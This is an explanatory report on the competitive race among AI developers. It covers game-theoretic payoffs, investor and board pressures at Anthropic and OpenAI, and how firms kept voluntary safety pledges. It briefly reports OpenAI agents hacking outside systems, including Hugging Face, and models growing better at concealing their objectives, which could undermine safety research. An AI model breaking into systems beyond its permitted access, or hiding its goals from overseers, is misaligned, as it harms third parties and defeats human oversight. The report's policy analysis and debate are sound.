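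In most industries, a company that is three months behind can catch up or live with the gap, but that gap is harder to accept when each AI model helps build the next one.

If two companies follow the same path three months apart, the gap in time never changes, but the gap in capability grows because progress accelerates. On Gan's 18-month path, the leader needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance and about three to cover the second. When the leader reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, its rival is only halfway there.

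For a company that expects this, the payoffs in the two-company game change. The lone racer might get 20 instead of 10, and the company that holds back alone might get 0 instead of 2. Racing would then gain a company 12 points instead of 2 if its rival holds back, and 4 instead of 2 if its rival races. A penalty just large enough to stop the first race would be far too small to stop this one.

A lead may not last, because researchers change jobs, ideas leak, and competitors can study a released model. But a company that uses its best model internally before selling it gives competitors less to study. In June, AI researcher Jeremy Howard criticised Anthropic for using its top model for frontier research while restricting others from doing so (quoted in Willison, 2026). He proposed that the lab with the best model should not use it for this research, while everyone else could. This would narrow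 the lead, but it wouldn't freeze the frontier as Howard claimed, because the second-placed lab could use the model to build a better one.

### "Someone worse will build it"

If rivals will race anyway, a careful company might do more good by staying in the race. If it left, a less careful company would take the lead, and it would lose its influence over how the others behave. Anthropic wrote in June that a pause by one lab would change which lab leads but accomplish much less than a coordinated pause. Amodei extends the argument to countries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

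Safety researchers also need advanced models to study. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, since the models of the time couldn't deceive or plan well enough for researchers to learn much about the dangers. He calls current models a gold mine of insight by comparison. If he is right, a company that left the frontier would gradually lose the ability to do the most useful safety research, unless others gave it access to their models.

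One weakness of the argument is that every company can make it, since each can believe it is the most careful even though at most one is. In Time, Katja Grace, a researcher who has surveyed AI scientists about the risks, compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks he will do it more carefully than Bob, who might sprint anyway. If Bob thinks the same way, they both sprint.

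The argument also assumes that an extra competitor does no harm. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with the table's settings and teams that know nothing about capabilities, going from three teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 33 percent to zero. Gan likewise finds that more labs make each lab race harder. Both assume that all labs are equally careful, which a company making this argument would dispute. Still, for the argument to hold, the company must improve its rivals' behaviour, or the safety of whoever wins, by enough to outweigh the competitive pressure it adds.

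A company's safety work can also make a rival's system safer, even if the company loses the race. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives an example in which a rival puts all its effort into speed, and half of the first player's safety work also protects the rival's system. The first player does best by putting all its effort into safety, because making the rival's victory safer is worth more than the chance of winning it gives up. Grace chose the numbers to make this point, and the answer would be different for a company whose rivals ignored its research. Still, having a reckless rival isn't enough by itself to justify racing.

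### The race to the top

Amodei's main answer to these objections is the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains that this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, not building safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Amodei's best example is recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. When a candidate accepts a job, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in X after a few candidates have said this. He reports a similar effect among customers and in the media. Competition for talent, which normally pushes companies to move faster, also pushes them to be more careful in this case.

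Amodei says the leading company can pull others upwards more strongly, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds that a company that isn't in the lead can still pull others upwards to some extent.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses both of Amodei's concessions against him. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so induces others to do both. He considers Anthropic's "top" badly inadequate, so he thinks this is a poor trade, especially if a company can set an example from second place. He likes the recruitment story but worries that candidates may praise something because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters. Even so, he thinks the effects are usually good.

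It is hard to say how much Anthropic has sped up the field. The forum post *Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent* calls the race to the top a failure, but points out that Musk founded xAI before Anthropic had released its first Claude model. At least one major competitor would therefore have entered the field anyway.

The hope of attracting talent probably does lead companies to adopt safer practices, but mainly ones that set them back less than the talent helps them. In the two-company game, racing is worth 2 points more than holding back, so a good reputation would have to be worth more than 2 points to change the decision. A company could easily gain more than it loses by publishing a risk report, but probably not by giving up months of progress, particularly once AI does much of the research. Amodei's own proposals follow the same pattern. In September he committed Anthropic to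 letting outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever its rivals did, but wrote that limits on the pace of progress would need coordination across the industry.

### What would make the game less bleak

The game changes completely if racing is likely to be disastrous for the winner too. Suppose that if either company races, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The original scores then become:

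| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 1.4, B gets 7 |
| **A races** | A gets 7, B gets 1.4 | A gets 2.8, B gets 2.8 |

A now does better by holding back if B does, with a payoff of 8 rather than 7, but it still does better by racing if B races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, because neither company gains by changing course alone. Assurance matters in this version because, with these numbers, A should hold back only if it is more than about 58 percent sure that B will.

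The race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster passes 20 percent, or sooner if disaster is worse than getting nothing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, works out the threshold for a similar game between two countries or companies. The threshold is 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The post notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or higher, so by their own estimates a mutual halt could be stable.

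That conclusion depends on how much someone wants to win. A commenter on the post argued that building superintelligence soon could let an individual decision-maker live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Someone who thought winning was as good as disaster was bad would have reason to race as long as the chance of disaster was below 50 percent.

The danger can also restrain companies that don't care about humanity. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits, which a disaster would end. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At moderate risk, both racing and restraint are stable, as in the stag hunt, and at high risk only restraint is. But Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that once enough firms are competing, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value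 for them.

Reducing the difference between winning and losing would also help. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines another possibility, a binding promise by the winner to share very large profits. Gan finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their findings immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, labs would publish late or withhold some findings, and whatever they did publish would also reach foreign rivals.

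Racing may not be in AI companies' interest, even though they are doing it. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The fact that other cities are bringing in horses is not a good reason for a city to want one. If the companies have misjudged the danger, better evidence about it could slow them down.

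However, both companies have to hold this belief. Suppose A puts the chance of disaster at 30 percent and B puts it at 5 percent. B expects 9.5 if it races alone and 8 if both hold back, so B races whatever A does. If A knows this, it expects 2.8 from racing and 1.4 from holding back, so it races too.

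## How do investors, owners and staff affect the decision to slow down?

Executives, directors, shareholders, suppliers and staff all influence a company's decision to slow down, and each group would lose something different by waiting. The two-company game leaves out these differences because it treats each company as a single player.

### Why a delay is expensive

AI developers order computing power years ahead and plan to pay for much of it with revenue from models they have not yet trained. If they release a model late, that revenue is delayed, but they still have to pay most of the bills on schedule.

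*We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) reported from a leaked prospectus that Anthropic had agreed to buy $518 billion of computing power and could cancel little of it. A month later, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the total at roughly $800 billion. That is almost 12 years of revenue at the rate Anthropic earned from July to September, when it took in $16.8 billion. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

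The plan works only if revenue keeps growing very fast. Anthropic's grew 45 percent in those three months. If it kept growing at that rate for another year, Anthropic would take in about $185 billion over the year. If a delayed model held revenue flat for the first three months before that growth resumed, Anthropic would take in about $128 billion, with much the same computing bills. No company can count on growth like that, so the real loss would probably be smaller. Existing models also keep selling during a pause in training, at least until a rival offers something better, which can happen quickly. Mowshowitz considered 45 percent a poor result, and attributed it partly to customers disliking several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them.

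A pause of a few months would not bankrupt Anthropic. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before its share offering, and that more cash came in than went out in the first half of 2026. Anthropic can also cancel some of its contracts early. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an investor newsletter by capefearadvisors, describes a deal under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore cut this expense during a slowdown, but SpaceX, which owns a rival AI developer, could also withdraw the computing power.

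Suppliers and lenders have financial reasons to want Anthropic to keep growing. The same newsletter reports that a separate company took on about $35 billion of debt to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, a chipmaker, guaranteed $29 billion of that debt.

OpenAI is under similar pressure. It plans to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, an average of $120 billion a year if the plan covers the five years from 2026. A company that expects to raise money again has to keep persuading investors that it will continue to grow, so investors can influence its pace even without a vote.

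### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO) on October 26, 2026. In it, the company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said some of its own staff shared this concern, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The risk section took up 93 of the 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX's earlier risk section was 38 pages long.

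Anthropic warned investors that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Its models also do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. The company added that models had become better at concealing their objectives, which might make their alignment harder to measure. It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident.

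Anthropic presented ambitious growth plans alongside these warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the leaked version set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Mowshowitz interprets recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic told investors that without it the company would lose to its rivals. He also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone. Investors were therefore investing in the same process that Amodei had asked the industry to pace six weeks earlier.

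The warnings did not deter investors. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 10, Anthropic expected to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Nine days later, investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion, and the shares closed 17 percent higher on their first day of trading, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

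Risk warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence of caution, because US law requires companies to disclose serious risks to investors, and a company that has disclosed a danger is harder to sue over it later. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to look like a normal company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it clearly comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public".

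### OpenAI's delayed offering

In an interview published on September 12, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much to do on safety, alignment and cooperation with governments. He called it an "ill-advised moment" for an offering (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Later that month, he said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions".

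His reasoning is plausible. A newly listed company has to explain a pause to thousands of shareholders while its share price falls, whereas a private company can settle the matter with a few large investors. But OpenAI gave up little by delaying its listing. Basu writes that it was seeking at least $30 billion privately at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would mean selling only about 2 percent of the company. The delay removes the pressure from public shareholders, but the main pressure remains because private investors also expect a return.

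Staying private also makes OpenAI harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic had to publish its commitments, its voting arrangements and a long list of risks, under laws that penalise false statements. OpenAI can put off most of these disclosures until it lists its shares.

### Who can put safety before profit

Directors of ordinary companies have some freedom to choose safety over quick profits. US courts rarely overrule directors who can connect a decision to the company's long-term interests, and avoiding a catastrophe would easily count as one. Anthropic and OpenAI have added further protections.

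Both companies are public benefit corporations. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose, which is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty protects directors who choose to slow down, but doesn't require them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so a member of the public harmed by a model can't sue on this ground. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A company can also give up its public benefit status, as Musk's xAI did in 2024, according to CNBC.

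Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and who elect and can remove a majority of its directors. In late October it had four trustees, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

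The Trust can't order Anthropic to stop a training run. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives the Trust no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a model against Amodei's wishes, the trustees would need directors willing to overrule him, or would have to replace any who weren't.

Even that majority has been fragile. The business ethics professor Kingston noted that the Trust's appointees first outnumbered the other directors in April 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the four board seats filled by the Trust was empty by early October. This left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Amodei, who as chief executive could break a tie.

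Others can also override the Trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. Mowshowitz concludes from the October prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it under the new structure. The Trust's governing agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check all its conditions.

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. The founders keep this power however many new shares Anthropic issues, until fewer than three of them remain in the group for 90 days. If most of them can't agree, the share follows the public's vote. This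 arrangement protects a decision to slow down or speed up from shareholders who oppose it.

**The OpenAI Foundation.** When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent became the OpenAI Foundation and kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the new for-profit company. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require those directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security questions. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can also halt a release.

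On paper, OpenAI's arrangement is a stronger restraint than Anthropic's, because the committee can act on a particular model. But the Foundation held about a quarter of the company at the time of the restructuring, so a costly halt would also shrink its own endowment. Anthropic's Trust has no such conflict. The agreements might also change. If OpenAI's structure hurt its valuation in an IPO, a critic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify them.

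| Power | Who can use it | Known use to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing profit against public benefit | Directors of Anthropic and OpenAI | None, though it may influence decisions privately |
| Choosing most of Anthropic's directors | The Trust | None; it has only appointed directors |
| 50.1 percent of Anthropic's general votes | The co-founders, jointly | None; the share dates from November 2026 |
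| Appointing and removing OpenAI's directors | The OpenAI Foundation | None |
| Halting an OpenAI release | The Foundation's safety committee | None |

OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 show that the company can stop work, but there is no public evidence that the Foundation ordered them.

In November 2023, before the restructuring, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. This showed that a board with full legal authority can still be forced to reverse a decision if staff and investors side with the chief executive, although the dispute was not about stopping a particular model.

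### Staff as a check

Staff often learn of problems before directors do. They can warn managers, go to the authorities or the press, or resign, and a developer can't easily replace its best researchers.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years as a researcher there. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Associated Press' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that his posts reached 100 million people. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to leave. He told her, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Giving up his equity makes it hard to dismiss his warning as self-interested, but it does not show that his forecast is right.

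Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he agreed with Coxon about the danger, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quotes him defending the company, saying it "is trying its best" but does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators. Coxon may have influenced the timing, but Anthropic continued development.

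Pachocki gave his warning two days before Coxon's. Axios quotes him as writing that an all-out race "seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped how much could go wrong. As OpenAI's chief scientist, he has far more power to act on his warning than Coxon did, and he chose to stay. A senior scientist who stays can argue against a dangerous training run, but also gives the company expertise and credibility while the work continues.

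On September 29, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu notes that the report came out while Altman was on stage presenting new products, including a personal assistant. Earlier that month, after OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI told Axios that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, admitted that it had no such policy yet and called that "the big issue". Better reporting would help outsiders learn of incidents sooner, but it would not by itself make executives act on warnings before an incident happens.

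Legal protection for staff is limited. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to managers able to deal with it. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. An engineer on another team who notices the same problem may not qualify for these protections. The law also does not protect employees who take a complaint straight to social media, as Coxon did.

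Money can keep staff quiet even where the law protects them. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements that could cost them equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the practice after a public outcry, but any employee with shares still has a financial reason to stay silent, which grows with the company's value.

### Restraint or speed?

On balance, these pressures favour speed. Computing bills, competitors' releases and the value of employees' shares all push a company forward without anyone having to make a decision. Slowing down requires a director, trustee or executive to act, usually on disputed evidence and with drawbacks they can see immediately.

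Leaders can choose to accept that cost. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned investors that it might lose customers over the dispute, but kept its position. However, that restraint limited how customers use its models and did not require Anthropic to fall behind in building them.

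Slowing down also appears to cost the leaders of these companies less than the commitments suggest. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the choice may be "between historic riches and slightly less historic riches". Anthropic's founders hold enough votes to accept less money without their shareholders' permission, so investors are a weaker excuse for them than for most executives.

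Staff could push a company toward slowing down if they acted together. OpenAI's employees reversed a board decision in 2023 by threatening to quit together, and researchers could use the same threat to demand a pause. The more than 1,200 who signed the July petition instead asked the US government to help slow everyone down.

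## Did companies keep the promises they made to governments?

AI companies have kept many of their promises to governments, but they have kept the easy ones far more reliably than those that would have let outsiders check their work. They made these promises in two main rounds, first to the White House in July 2023 and then to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Neither round included a penalty for breaking a promise.

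### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to:

1. have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming)
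2. share information about risks with governments and each other
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
4. reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
6. report publicly on their models' capabilities, limits and safety tests
7. research the risks AI poses to society
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

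The companies accepted a general duty to make sure their products were safe before release. But none of the eight commitments required them to hold back a model that did badly in testing, so a company could keep all eight without slowing down.

The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulation covering the same issues took effect. The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place.

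### How the companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies. The three-page White House document included no test for whether a company had kept its promises, so the team turned its wording into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored every company on each indicator, using what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

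The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple came last with 13.3 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7.

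Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, with an average score of 92.2 percent. That average is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images and got full marks anyway. The other half averaged 83.9 percent, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as both 17 and 22.9 percent, but the individual company scores average about 17 percent. Rewards for reporting vulnerabilities had the second-lowest average, 34.4 percent, which is surprising because a reward scheme works only if people know about it.

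Some individual indicators show the contrast more clearly:

| Part of the promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reporting what their models can do | 16 |
| Joining a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Red-teaming for every risk listed | 2 |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Empowering trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Running a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
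| Helping citizens understand AI | 0 |

Even without a promise, companies would describe their models' abilities to sell them. Giving the government non-public information has no such commercial benefit, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for doing so, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

### What the scores can and cannot show

A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues found too little public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. Only the sixth commitment was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Some of the companies also barely develop models of their own, so they have few weights to protect.

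A point is also limited evidence that a company behaved well. The researchers relied on companies' own statements and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so a company could earn a point by describing a practice it followed badly. They also gave credit for constructive steps even when the company's other actions undermined those steps. Meta's work with child-protection groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

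The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed how companies behaved. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because its business practices fitted the commitments better. Measuring the commitments' effect would require comparing each company's behavior before and after it signed, which the study does not do.

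The study does show that the public could not confirm nearly half of what these companies had promised.

### The Seoul commitments

On May 21, 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies made more demanding promises. According to AGORA's text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models and set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If they could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Keeping this promise could slow a company down because it covers training as well as release. However, each company would set its own thresholds and judge whether a model had crossed them.

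The companies also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. This was the easiest promise to check. Days before the deadline, MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined the pledge, bringing the total to 20 companies.

The table follows METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks, as it stood in March and December 2025.

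| Signatories | Framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Published before they signed |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | Published by the deadline or within weeks of it |
| Magic, Nvidia | Joined in February 2025 and published by March |
| xAI | Only a draft by March 2025; full version by December |
| IBM, Samsung | Published related documents, but no framework for severe risks |
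| 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None by December 2025 |

Twelve of the 20 companies published what METR counted as a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) concludes that the other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, failed to honour their commitment.

Mistral, the leading European developer, and Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Yet Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed a public statement calling for a much stricter measure across the whole industry, a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

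The Seoul promise required companies to publish a framework and specified what it had to contain. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks. Nine include capability thresholds, but only six include conditions for halting both development and release: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the original 16 signatories shortly after the deadline. It found that ten had left at least one part of the commitment unfulfilled. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B-.

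### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The Seoul signatories also promised to report publicly on their models and to explain what part outsiders played in assessing them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. In April, Fortune (2025) asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model. Google did not answer, although it had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute. It published a six-page model card three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June.

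In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that they also objected to the lack of detail about outside evaluations. Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling the Seoul commitments. It said its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". But Google has also said it shared the model with the institute only after releasing it in March.

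PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* treats the release as a clear breach. Google has some defence on timing, because the Seoul signatories set no deadline for reporting on a new model and Google described the March version as a preview. To close this gap, the lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. Their definition is more sensible, because people can misuse a preview as easily as a final version.

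Google's position on government testing is weaker. The companies had promised to explain how governments were involved in assessing their models, "if at all", so Google could have kept the promise by saying that no government had tested the model before release. But it did not answer Fortune in April, and in August the lawmakers were still complaining that it would not confirm whether the British institute had taken part.

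### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies more broadly on their safety practices. For the fourth edition of its index, published in July 2026, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using 37 indicators in six domains. Five companies also answered its survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the domains that matched their expertise, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades.

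In the overall scores below, an A is worth 4. "Existential safety" means preparing for extreme risks from AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
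| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

No company, including those that say they are building superintelligence, got better than a D+ for existential safety. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

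The institute has taken a side in this debate. When it published the previous edition in December 2025, its president, Max Tegmark, complained that US AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants" and were lobbying against binding safety standards, according to The American Bazaar. Its views also affect what it measures. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. But these are only two of 37 indicators, so they probably don't explain most of the gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

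A bigger problem is that the institute has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. A company that discloses a lot can therefore rank higher than one that takes the same precautions without publicising them. The ranking still deserves some weight, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were also the top three in Wang and colleagues' study, which used different indicators and judges.

### How the promises failed

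Vague wording may have weakened the promises most, because it is hard to show that a company has broken an unclear one. The first seven White House signatories limited their commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If the frontier moves with every release, the commitments never apply to a company whose models stay behind it. The September version fixed this by comparing each model with the company's own best one.

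OpenAI took advantage of a similar gap in 2025, when it announced that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". The Seoul commitments may well have allowed this, since they cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and OpenAI already had models that scored higher on many tests.

Safety frameworks often have the same weakness. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria and found the commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

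Missed deadlines are much easier to prove. xAI had only a draft framework a month after the Paris summit, though it eventually finished one. The delay mattered because xAI was meanwhile training and selling models without a final version of the rules meant to govern them.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its safety framework, even when the framework is clear. The 2025 paper *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* names only Anthropic and G42 as having committed to commission such reviews. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

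At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four major developers agreed to let the British government's institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given it access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The following month, the companies at the Seoul summit promised only to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". In December 2026, a White House body gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

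The clearest breaches are by companies that never published a framework. Mistral promised one by a specific date and still didn't have it 16 months later, which breaks the promise under any reading of the text. Google's failure to explain the government's role in testing Gemini 2.5 Pro is also hard to defend. Most other accusations depend on a disputed interpretation or on evidence that only the company has.

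### What the pledges achieved

The Seoul commitments probably led several companies to write safety frameworks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had them, but Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs close to the commitments' deadline, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign and have no frameworks.

The effect of the White House commitments is harder to isolate. Wang and colleagues cite an MIT Technology Review assessment, which found that after one year the original signatories had made progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing and public reporting. Six of the eight companies that make audio or image models also help run an industry group that sets standards for labelling AI-generated content.

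In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and considers voluntary commitments by frontier developers the weakest in design, but includes them because they were the mechanism in operation for the most capable systems. Lawmakers have also built on these commitments. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which makes a central part of the Seoul promise a legal duty.

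## What became of the companies' own rules for when to stop?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all rewritten their safety frameworks since 2023. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now promise less about stopping work than they did at first. OpenAI loosened its rules in 2025 and began to tighten them in 2026, after its agents broke into another company's systems.

### From a test to a decision

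Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a threshold works in practice. The threshold covered any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic went through four steps:

1. Staff tested how much the model helped. In one trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model as with the internet alone.
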